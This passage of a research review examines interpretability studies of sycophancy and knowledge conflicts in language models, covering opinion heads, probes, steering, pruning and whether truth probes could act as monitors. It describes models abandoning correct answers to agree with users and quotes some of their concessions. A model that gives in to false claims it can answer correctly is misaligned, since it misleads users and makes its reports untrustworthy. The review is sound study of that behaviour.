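| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Ablation is the cleaner test because it removes something without adding anything from another run. If the model then answers "helium", it must have produced that answer from the deceptive prompt itself. Chen and colleagues therefore show that researchers can restore the right answer under pressure, but not that it stays readable while the model gives the wrong one. Their probes measured only the output of selected heads, and the model might represent an assessment of the choices elsewhere, for example at the tokens of the choices themselves.

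### What an opinion head carries

A head that only copied the letter B from the user's sentence would pass every test so far. Chen and colleagues tried three variations to rule this out. The first used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, so there were no letters to copy. In the second, the user proposed the wrong answer in a later turn, after the model had given the right one. In the third, the user described an answer without using any of its words, so that hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The early heads' effects in these variations correlated with their effects in the original format at 0.85, 0.73 and 0.86 respectively, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same each time.

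The opinion heads also seem to pass on a reference to the user's answer, which later layers use to find the answer itself. The researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. The output of an answer-retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer much more likely. The output of an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect. This is expected if it meant something like "the one the user named", since the user named a different answer in the second prompt. Prakash and colleagues found a similar process for characters' beliefs, in which the model first recorded a reference, "the first drink", and then looked up the word.

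It is less clear whether the heads represent an attributed belief or only a stated claim, because Chen and colleagues did not vary who held the opinion. To compare Llama before and after instruction tuning, they replaced the opinion with the bare assertion "The answer is (B)." Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, but the average effect of the tuned model's ten strongest was more than twice that of the same heads before tuning (0.116 against 0.051). The effect of the answer-retrieval heads hardly changed (0.117 against 0.118). Tuning seems to have strengthened the influence of assertions on an existing answering process. This fits Schouten and colleagues' observation that tuned models tend to take a prompt's premises at face value.

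### "Are you sure?" works differently

Users often object without proposing an alternative. When the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the early heads' effects correlated at just 0.27 with their effects when the user named a wrong answer, and the two cases shared four of their top ten heads. Several heads that mattered only for this kind of pushback strongly encoded the right answer in the second turn. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads push the model towards a different answer by suppressing the right one.

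The probe can still read the right answer when the model abandons it. But the model had already written that answer in its first reply, so a head could be encoding the model's previous answer from the transcript. If the first answer had been wrong, the head might have encoded that instead. Repeating the probe on questions where the first reply was wrong would show whether the heads track correctness or only the previous reply. After bare pushback, Mistral abandoned the right answer on 10.7% of the questions it could answer correctly. Gemma did so on 0.8%, which left too few cases to examine.

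### Erased, never retrieved or rerouted

Earlier studies had found the same boundary in the layers and drawn different conclusions from it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a wrong opinion before each question and found that seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models could not have answered unaided. The logit lens showed that Llama-3.1-8B's preferences with and without the opinion separated around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt contained an opinion, the right answer did not gain a strong lead in any layer.

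Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but failed retrieval seems a better description for an answer that never ranked first. The logit lens cannot show which description is right, because it detects only information already in the form the output step uses. It missed the opinion at layer 12 for the same reason, and it could miss an assessment too.

They also patched activations in both directions. Patching activations from the plain run into the opinion run reduced Llama's agreement with users by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement in the plain run to 47%. However, they patched layer 32, Llama's last, where the vector already contains the finished answer, so the patch carries that answer over. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can copy the right answer in from another run, but not whether it was still present in the run where the user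 was wrong.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that the model's representation of the right answer is erased outright. They gave models medical exam questions followed by a hint that a person of a stated rank "thinks the answer is B". The hinted answer overtook the right one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the same layers at which Chen and colleagues saw retrieval begin. Joswin and colleagues then trained probes to read the correct letter from runs without a hint, and applied them to runs with one. On questions where a physician's hint had flipped Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05.

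Joswin and colleagues take this as proof that the hint erased the right answer. But in runs without a hint, the model nearly always writes the correct letter, so the probes could have learned to detect the letter it is about to write. Such a probe would score close to zero on flipped questions by definition, because there the model writes the wrong letter. They also tried a non-linear probe, in case the answer had changed form, but it has the same problem because they trained it on the same runs. A fairer test would train on hinted runs with the correct letter as the label. Even then, a probe that detected only the hinted letter could rule it out and guess the right one a third of the time, so the baseline should be higher than the usual 25%.

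One of their own examples suggests that the hint doesn't erase the model's medical knowledge. When asked about a diabetic patient who had gone without insulin, Gemma wrote out its reasoning and derived low bicarbonate in the urine, both with and without the hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that listed high bicarbonate.

The two studies also disagree about authority. Joswin and colleagues found that a board-certified physician's hint cut Llama's accuracy to 15% on questions it had answered correctly, and that the effect weakened with each step down to a first-year student. Giving experts somewhat more weight is sensible, since their testimony is better evidence. Wang and colleagues, however, found that a user's stated expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4%. Their users described themselves before asking the question, while the physician was a third party whose view came after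 the question, and either difference could matter.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens at the moment of retrieval, using passages that argued for a wrong answer. It found a few "decision heads" in the middle layers, the strongest in layer 17 of a Llama 3 model, that copy whichever option they attend to. In the space of the head's output, the four options form the corners of a triangular pyramid. Successful persuasion moved the output from the correct answer's corner to the wrong one's in a single jump, whereas a gradual loss of confidence would have left it somewhere in between.

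The persuasive passage works by changing where the decision heads attend. Attention depends on how well a vector at the last token matches a vector at each option. Sun and colleagues found the decisive change in the options' vectors, in a single feature that earlier heads write after reading keywords in the passage. Chen and colleagues found the decisive change at the last token. The order of the text may explain the difference. Sun's passages came before the options and could influence the options' vectors, while in Chen's comparison of base and tuned models, the claim came after the options, too late to change their vectors.

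The identity of every option stays readable at its own tokens under persuasion. This supports misdirected retrieval over erasure, but "this is option D" is different information from "this option is right". Sun and colleagues show that the heads can still copy the right option if something points them to it, but not that the model still represents it as right.

### Does the model register the error?

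*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues most firmly for the third possibility, and also uses Sydney as its example. For each of twelve open models, Pandey compared prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion with prompts in which the user states a right one, and separately compared false statements with true ones. Typically, about two thirds of the top-ranked attention heads were the same in both comparisons. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%.

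The heads that Pandey's comparison finds are unlikely to be Chen's opinion heads, since silencing opinion heads makes a model agree less. Chen and colleagues point out that both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion, so the comparison finds heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. This makes them more interesting for anyone looking for the model's own assessment. They may well carry a signal that the user is wrong, and the model needs that signal to resist the false claim.

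This comparison doesn't show that the signal is present when the model agrees with a wrong opinion. Gemma-2-2B resisted 72% of the wrong opinions, and the comparison averages those cases with the ones where it gave in. The average could differ between right and wrong opinions even if the signal were absent whenever the model gave in. Pandey also read the activations at the end of the prompt, where they contain information about the coming reply. A model that mostly rejects wrong opinions and mostly answers "false" to false statements would show a signal for "no" in both cases.

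The stable accuracy is also a problem for the claim. If these heads detected errors, silencing them should make the model worse at it. Perhaps other heads can take over when no user is pressing the model, but then the shared heads are not where the model mainly evaluates facts. (For Qwen3-8B, Pandey reports that accuracy stayed at 50%, what guessing would achieve if half of the statements are true.) So Pandey shows that a signal related to truth affects whether models give in. Showing that models register the error and agree anyway would require finding the signal in the 28% of cases where Gemma agreed.

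Ying and colleagues came closer to that test by probing answers that Llama 3.3 70B had changed to match a user who claimed expertise. If the model still represented these answers as false, their ordinary truth probes should have detected many of them, but the probes failed even after the researchers filtered the questions by whether the original answer had been correct. Their combined probe succeeded, but it may have relied on signs that the model was giving in to the user rather than on an assessment that the answer was false.

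### Predicting agreement is a different task

That ambiguity affects every probe whose labels record whether the model agreed. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) challenged two small models with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to separate conversations in which the model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one from those in which it kept the correct answer. A probe on Gemma-3-4B's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy. But the examples include the model's second reply, and when the model gave in, that reply often opened with an apology or with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" The probe may have needed little more than these openings to tell the conversations apart.

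A probe that predicts sycophantic behaviour does not measure the model's assessment of the user's claim. It would give the same reading whether the model had come to represent the claim as true or agreed while still representing it as false. Genadi and colleagues offer some direct evidence that sycophancy and the model's assessment are distinct. The average cosine similarity between their sycophancy directions and the truthfulness directions found in earlier research was −0.22. Steering along the truthfulness directions made answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model abandoned a correct one.

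Steering along the sycophancy directions in selected attention heads lowered the sycophancy rate from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma. Steering along random directions gave 42.7% and 45.1% respectively, so part of Llama's improvement might come simply from disturbing the model. In one steered reply, Gemma still apologised for its earlier correct answer but then repeated it. The experiment shows that steering can restore correct answers, but not whether those answers could be read from inside the model before steering.

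If sycophancy were a single thing inside a model, probes and steering vectors for one kind should work on another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with two kinds of surrender. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it first stays neutral on a contested question and then adopts the user's view. The probes' AUROC was:

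| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering results were similar. In Gemma, the vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and transferred vectors had much less effect. Using a separate vector for each kind in Llama reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined vector.

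Gemma's shared direction likely represents giving in, or the language of giving in. It cannot represent factual truth, because contested opinions have no agreed truth. Baez and colleagues read the activations at the token that ends the model's reply, after the model has already written something like "you're right", so the difference between the two models could partly reflect how they word their concessions. They do not test whether the correct answer can still be read from the activations under pressure, and their steering results show only that researchers can make the model hold its position more often.

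Pandey compared related directions before the reply and found that the direction for agreement on contested opinions was almost at right angles to the one for factual sycophancy in all five models tested. This differs from the result of Baez and colleagues but does not contradict it, because the directions they each call "sycophancy" measure different properties. Pandey's factual direction contrasted wrong opinions with right ones, whereas that of Baez and colleagues contrasted giving in with holding firm.

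*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) controls for the wording of concessions with matched pairs of conversations. The pressure and the assistant's agreeing reply are the same in both, and only the truth of the user's claim differs, so a probe can't succeed by detecting an apology. The resulting probe is close to an ordinary truth probe. It carries the usual risk of tracking how likely a claim sounds, and it provides little evidence about what a model does when it writes its own reply.

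*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) trains a truth probe on neutral prompts, applies it when the model is under pressure, and compares the result with the explanation the model writes. In principle, a monitor needs this comparison. But the study uses the same probe to decide which cases count as the model "knowing" the truth. If a user's claim shifts the probe's scores, as preceding text shifted those of other truth probes, the selection will be wrong in the cases the study is meant to examine.

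### When the model reasons before answering

In all the retrieval studies so far, the model answered immediately. Models that write out their reasoning can reach the right answer and later switch to a wrong one. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) built conversations in which a user reveals a personal stake and then suggests a wrong answer to a science question. Without this pressure, the model could usually answer correctly. In one conversation, the user says their grandmother lost her village to a tsunami, then suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are what typically occur at the boundaries of tectonic plates. Early in its reasoning, the model favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, by odds of about 220 to 1. Then it wrote that, given what had happened to the village, it was leaning towards the user's suggestion, and the odds shifted to about 11 to 1 in favour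 of that suggestion.

Duszenko calls such a sentence a sycophantic anchor. To find one, Duszenko stops the model's reasoning just before a sentence and just after it, and lets the model finish 20 times from each point. The sentence's importance is the share of correct answers without it minus the share with it. If 16 of 20 answers are correct without the sentence and 4 of 20 are correct with it, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, above the main threshold of 0.5.

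For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained an anchor this strong, while 13% of the correct responses contained a sentence that helped as much. Duszenko concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on single sentences, while correct reasoning is spread across many. Some of that contrast may be arithmetic, because a model that would already be right 80% of the time can lose 50 percentage points in one sentence but can gain at most 20.

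Probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 74% to 85%. The corresponding probes reached 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and 73% to 78% at the anchors. Duszenko takes the lower figures to rule out a decision made in the prompt. This is plausible for Llama, but for Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 76.8%, so about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was present before the model generated any text.

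An anchor's wording may give it away, since these sentences mention "the user" about ten times as often as correct ones do. Duszenko therefore trained a second classifier that saw only which words each sentence contained. With a looser threshold of 0.2, the balanced accuracies were:

| Model | Probe on activations | Words only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
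| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

Only Llama's probe clearly adds information beyond what a simple text classifier finds. That classifier ignores word order and everything before the sentence, so one that used the full text well might close some of the gap. Falcon combines attention with a second kind of memory that the probe did not cover. Duszenko suggests that the missing signal is stored there, but did not test this. The other probes may have learned little beyond the wording of the text.

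The anchors show that a right answer can be readable early in the reasoning and later stop being the most likely one. This is closer to overwriting than anything in the studies of immediate answers, although it happens in text the model produces. The odds also come from asking the model to complete "the answer is", so they measure the answer it would give at each point.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) has the clearest case of a model retrieving an answer but not giving it. It examines cases where reasoning models under sustained pressure reason correctly in writing but give in to the pressure in their final answer. In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most probable of the four directly after the reasoning. The paper calls this measurement behavioural because it uses the model's next-token probabilities. A correct chain of reasoning in the text makes the correct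 letter likely whatever the model's internal assessment is.

### What else depends on the same parts

If a false claim works by redirecting retrieval, the machinery involved may serve other purposes. Shapira and colleagues tested this by removing individual weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Let ℓ be the model's loss on a sycophantic reply, which is higher the less likely the model is to produce that reply. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by approximately

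−*w* · ∂ℓ/∂*w*

If a weight is 0.02 and the slope is −5, zeroing the weight raises the loss by 0.1 and makes the reply less likely. The researchers averaged this change in loss over 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest averages, about one weight in ten million.

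The pruned models gave in less often, including on new questions and under forms of pressure absent from the examples. They did about as well as before on reading, factual recall and coding. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when the source was right and the model's first answer was wrong. None of these sources appeared in the data used to choose which weights to prune.

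Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection with claims from reliable sources and no user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. By comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy reproduced 70% to 85% of them, so the overlap is substantial but only partial. They found no consistent evidence that the same weights support flattery about a user's work or undue approval of a user's moral views.

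The pruning restores some correct answers but, like Chen's ablation, does not show whether the model had represented them as correct while agreeing with the user. It also suggests testing whether a model without its opinion heads would still accept a correction from a user who was right. Chen and colleagues did not test this, though they did measure whether such a model could still answer plain questions.

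## When a document contradicts what the model learned, what happens to the learned answer?

A retrieved document can contradict the model just as a user can, and sometimes the document is right. A knowledge conflict occurs when the input contradicts what the model learned. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied such conflicts with a short prompt that later researchers have often reused. The prompt consists of the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about what the capital of Poland is. Either the learned answer, "Warsaw", or the document's answer, "London", can be sensible, because nothing in the prompt indicates whether the first sentence is a mistake or a premise to work from.

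Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave the learned answer to 43% of them and the document's answer to 26%. It gave the learned answer more often for countries that appeared frequently in its training text.

### Heads that copy and heads that recall

To find out where the two answers come from, Yu and colleagues measured how much each attention head favours one over the other. Each head adds a vector *o* to the residual stream, and the model's last step scores every word by comparing the stream with a vector *u* for that word. Leaving out a rescaling step, a head's direct contribution is

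o · (u_Warsaw − u_London)

which is positive if the head favours the learned answer. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured learned capitals, and one in layer 19 favoured the document's.

They then multiplied the layer-15 head's output by −0.7. The share of document answers rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of learned answers fell from 43% to 4%. This shows that one head can control the answer. But the result probably overstates the head's normal influence, because a negative factor makes the head's output count against "Warsaw" rather than just removing it. Strengthening the head raised learned answers only to 50%.

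The head promoted geographical words in general. The same intervention failed on other kinds of fact, such as which company develops a computer chip, where it made both answers less common. Yu and colleagues concluded that the head handles geography and is not a more abstract direction for truthfulness.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) generalized this in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They found that memory heads recall the learned answer, context heads copy the document's answer, and the conflict arises in the later layers, where the two outputs are combined. (The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B act earlier, before the model retrieves an answer.) Jin and colleagues scored each head by changing its output while holding all the other heads fixed, then removed the heads that worked against the answer they wanted. Across eight models, removing context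 heads raised the share of learned answers to questions about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, while removing memory heads raised the share of document answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

They also blocked the last token from attending to particular words. When GPT-2 XL gave the learned answer, hiding the document's city made that answer more likely, and hiding the country's name in the document made it less likely. So the model was recalling "Warsaw" partly from the first mention of "Poland". GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, and "London" comes after that mention, so it can't change the vectors there or remove the learned answer from them.

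A model that gives the learned answer isn't always recalling it from memory, though. When Jin and colleagues added a second sentence that named the right capital, GPT-2 XL preferred the right capital 97.6% of the time. But it was now copying the capital from the new sentence rather than recalling it from the country's name.

### The same head can change sides

The early account rested on one kind of conflict, a single sentence with the wrong word in it. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, added a harder kind, a coherent paragraph that supports the false claim with invented evidence. They removed heads from a small Gemma model one at a time and measured the change in the probability of the document's answer. These are the four heads whose removal raised it most in the single-sentence conflict:

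| Layer and head | Single false sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads held the document's answer back in one kind of conflict and supported it in the other. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads". By Jin's definition, a head whose removal helps the document's answer would be a memory head, but the reversal is the same under either name.)

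Combining more interventions did not always help more. With the coherent paragraph, the model gave the learned answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful component raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three together raised it to 0.24. Intervening on the top ten together raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten helped on its own.

Li and colleagues explain both results with a two-layer model that they constructed by hand. A head in its second layer attends to two places at once, the subject of the fact and the word that the document gives as the answer. The head produces the learned answer if

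exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and the document's answer otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the document's answer and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then writes the corresponding word. If C₁ is 2, C₂ is 1, and C₃ and C₄ are equal, the document's answer wins by about 7.4 to 2.7. The head finds the document's answer only with the help of a head in the first layer. If researchers remove that helper, the second head recalls the learned answer instead. Both heads looked like context heads in the intact model, so a method that removes all context heads removes the recall as well.

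Their own method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), selects only heads that help in every kind of conflict. It runs the model once to store those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of the stored outputs. Edits in early layers therefore can't change the corrections applied in later ones. The table shows the percentage of the Gemma model's answers that matched what it had learned, which in this case was correct, averaged over six kinds of fact.

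| Method | No conflict | Single false sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Jin's head removal | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuICE with one run only | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

Li and colleagues chose the heads using only questions about capitals, but the gains extended to questions about authors, athletes and companies. So the coherent paragraph had left the model's ability to recall these facts almost intact, even though its answers did not show it. Like the removal of opinion heads, this does not show that the learned answer was present anywhere in the unaltered run.

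### How often the document wins

Behavioural studies have reported very different rates of deference to the document. Models ignored it about 47% of the time in work by Longpre and colleagues, but followed it about 96% of the time in work by Xie and colleagues. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model sees only a document and a question, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the model has already committed to an answer, and how well it learned the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

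Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a given film, with one false sentence as the document. A further test on 100 questions varied only the instruction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model followed the document.

| Model | Document alone | After answering first | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
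| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

After first giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 followed the document on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of questions about popular ones. The other models showed a similar difference, except for Gemini, which showed only a tiny one.

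Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the "learned answers" were wrong or guesses, and a model loses little by giving up a guess. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 followed a lone document on 98.7% of questions even when the subject was popular. In the second situation, the model's first answer is part of the conversation, so the model could be copying it, as GPT-2 XL copied the right capital. The effect of popularity suggests that memory also contributes, since the first answer is in the conversation whether or not the subject is popular.

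The clearest result comes from comparing the two instructions. Given the same false sentence, Claude followed it in every case under one instruction and in 7.6% of cases under the other. The sentence had not erased the learned answer, and Claude's repeating it was not evidence that Claude represented it as true.

Even irrelevant text can suppress learned answers. Jeripity Venkata cites 2024 work by Cheng and others (not the Cheng of the typographic tests), in which six models disregarded the learned answer in over 60% of cases when a passage came before the question, whether or not the passage was relevant. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models by inserting about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false sentence and the question. This raised the share of answers that matched the document from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 38.8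 percentage points for one Ministral model. Coherent supporting passages, by contrast, made the document's answer more common in all 31 models.

The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B preferred the learned answer in 0% of cases when the prompt asked "What is the capital of Poland?" and in 95% of cases when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The phrase "of course" probably signals that a familiar fact comes next, and is unlikely to have changed which city the model takes to be the capital. A researcher who tried only one wording would have concluded either that the model always follows the document or that it almost always keeps its learned answer.

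### What tips the balance

If the answer depends so much on how a claim is presented, something inside the model must carry information about the presentation. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) varied how authoritative a claim sounds. Their prompts state either "The grass is definitely purple" or "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple", then ask for the colour of grass.

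They first took the average difference between confident and hesitant prompts in which the claim was true. In those prompts the document and the model's memory agree, so the resulting direction *s* can't simply encode which of them wins. They then turned to pairs of prompts with a false claim. For each pair they measured how far the activations lay along *s* (z = s · h) and exchanged only that quantity:

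h′_rumour = h_rumour + (z_confident − z_rumour) · s

If *z* is 2 for the rumour and 5 for the confident claim, this adds 3 units along *s* and changes nothing else in the rumour's activations. They made the opposite change to the confident prompt and repeated both changes at eight layers.

Shih and colleagues summarise the effect by adding the two changes in how often the model follows the claim and dividing by the original gap. Suppose a model follows 90% of confident claims and 10% of rumours, and the exchange changes these rates to 70% and 40%. The score is (0.2 + 0.3) / 0.8, or 62.5%. A Qwen model scored 68%, Llama 56% and OLMo 30%, while random directions scored about zero. Because the formula adds two changes, a complete exchange would score 200%, although Shih and colleagues describe the scores as the share of the authority effect that the exchange reproduces. The average change was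 34% of the gap for Qwen, 28% for Llama and 15% for OLMo. Authority along this direction does influence which source the model follows, but most of the influence must come through something else.

Adding a second direction at each layer raised the average effect in Qwen from 33% to 69% of the gap, but the extra effect was not specific to authority. Directions that Shih and colleagues fitted to shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 trials.

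The direction also transferred poorly. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colour questions scored 8.5%, compared with 57% for one learned from questions about materials. In a separate test with facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one topic separated confident claims from rumours on the other almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995), but changing the activations along it hardly affected the answers. The comparison with the colour experiment is not quite fair, because the researchers changed eight layers there and only one at a time in this test.

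Another result from the same test avoids that problem. Adding a few redundant sentences to the prompt cut the influence of authority on the model's answers from 45 percentage points to 12 for countries, and from 49 to 6.5 for states. A probe could still detect the claim's authority almost perfectly. A probe can therefore detect how trustworthy a source sounds without showing whether that will affect the model's answer.

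### When the question shows a picture

A document can also contradict what a model that accepts images has learned about something in a photograph. Unlike a typographic attack, this involves no writing in the picture. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a text with a false statement, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked a question that identified the subject either by name or with a photograph. They kept only cases in which the model could recognise the subject and recall the fact without the document, so a wrong answer can't be due to the model failing to recognise the subject or not knowing the fact.

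Models often followed the document when the question named the subject, but gave the answer they had learned when the question showed a picture of the subject instead. The table shows how often models gave the learned answer with each kind of question, for some of the largest gaps between the two and for one model with no such gap.

| Model | Question | Named | Pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2.2% | 83.0% |
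| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of a work | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Country of a building | 3.6% | 2.9% |

Other questions, such as a celebrity's year of birth, showed little or no difference. Asking models to reason in writing first did not remove the gap.

Paraselli and colleagues traced the cause with three experiments. In the first, they ablated the feed-forward parts at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. Earlier research had found that these parts retrieve learned facts about whatever the tokens refer to. The ablation pushed the models towards the document's answer for pictured subjects. It made much less difference for named subjects, perhaps because the feed-forward parts were already contributing little.

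The researchers next tested whether the document was suppressing the learned answer by masking attention so that the subject's tokens could not take in anything from the document. With named subjects, the models shifted strongly towards the learned answer. This shift largely disappeared when the researchers restored the feed-forward outputs from the unmasked run, so the document must act mainly through the feed-forward layers. Masking changed little with pictured subjects.

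The team suspected that recognising a picture takes more layers than reading a name, so that the model starts recalling the learned answer before it can connect the picture to the document. They tested this with back-patching, copying the activations at the image tokens from a late layer of a run without the false document into the first layer of a run with it. The model then started with the picture already recognised, and the rate of learned answers fell almost to the rate when subjects were named.

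In these models, a document about a named subject overrides the learned answer mostly by preventing its recall, so the learned answer doesn't reach the final layers to compete with the document's. This resembles the misdirected retrieval that Chen and colleagues saw when a user stated a false opinion. A probe for "Paris" at the subject's tokens may detect little, even if the model has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

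### False examples in the prompt

Older work found signs of the reverse order, with better answers in the middle of the network than at the end. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, with either correct or systematically wrong labels. They used the logit lens to read off the answer after each layer. Accuracy rose in much the same way through the early layers with both kinds of example, but the two accuracies diverged sharply at a "critical layer", around layers 13 and 14 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

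They also removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16. These are its average accuracies over 14 tasks, in per cent:

| Removed after layer 16 | Correct examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5 | 37.4 |
| Attention heads | 64.5 | 47.6 |
| Feed-forward parts | 65.8 | 38.0 |
| Everything | 64.0 | 47.7 |

Attention heads in the late layers caused most of the damage that occurred there. Some of them attended to earlier examples of the same class and copied their wrong labels. Removing just five such heads narrowed the gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9%. But false examples had already done some damage by the middle layers. With every layer after 16 removed, they still lowered GPT-J's score by about 16 points, compared with 28 in the full model. Removing late layers helped two other models much less, by 2.7 points for GPT-2 XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX.

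Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model represents the right label but imitates the wrong one. However, the wrong labels followed a consistent rule within each prompt, which suggests another reading. If every positive review is labeled "negative", a model that continues the pattern is doing the task as the prompt defines it. The middle layers might then reflect the ordinary meaning of the labels, while the late layers might reflect the meaning the prompt gives them.

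In a 2023 follow-up, Belrose and colleagues used the finding to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. But in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed that models also suppress correct predictions in the final layer during ordinary factual recall, so an earlier layer can look better even when nothing in the prompt is false. This could explain GPT-NeoX's result, since removing its late layers helped by about half a point even with correct examples, but it doesn't explain GPT-J's, where removal helped only when the examples were incorrect. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to the Poland prompt in 2026 and found that, in every model family, a preference for either answer became clear only in the second half of the layers. They saw no general pattern of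 the learned answer leading early and losing later.

### What a conflict probe detects

A probe that separates conflict cases from others could be responding to the fact that two answers compete, to the answer that is about to win, or to the claim that the model assesses as true. Ideal readouts of the three would differ as follows:

| Case | Do two answers compete? | Coming answer | Assessed as true |
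|---|---|---|---|
| The document names Warsaw | No | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| The document names London, and the model is told to use its own knowledge | Yes | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| The document names London, and the model is told to use only the document | Yes | London | Warsaw |
| A reliable document reports a change since training | Yes | The new fact | The new fact, if the model accepts it |

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) report that their probe can detect knowledge conflicts in Llama 3 models with up to 80.65% accuracy. However, all of their test prompts contained a conflict, and the labels recorded whether the model's response followed the prompt or its learned knowledge. The probe therefore predicts which source the response will follow rather than detecting a conflict. It used activations from the first token of the response, where the upcoming answer is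 easiest to detect.

The probes did well within one kind of task, but they may have done so by telling geography from sport, because the models mostly relied on memory for capitals and on the prompt for Olympic winners. When Bae and colleagues trained probes on these questions and tested them on programming tasks, accuracy stayed near 50% in most layers. The 80.65% is the highest value across all layers of three models, so it overstates how well a monitor built on this signal would work, though some of the signal may well be general.

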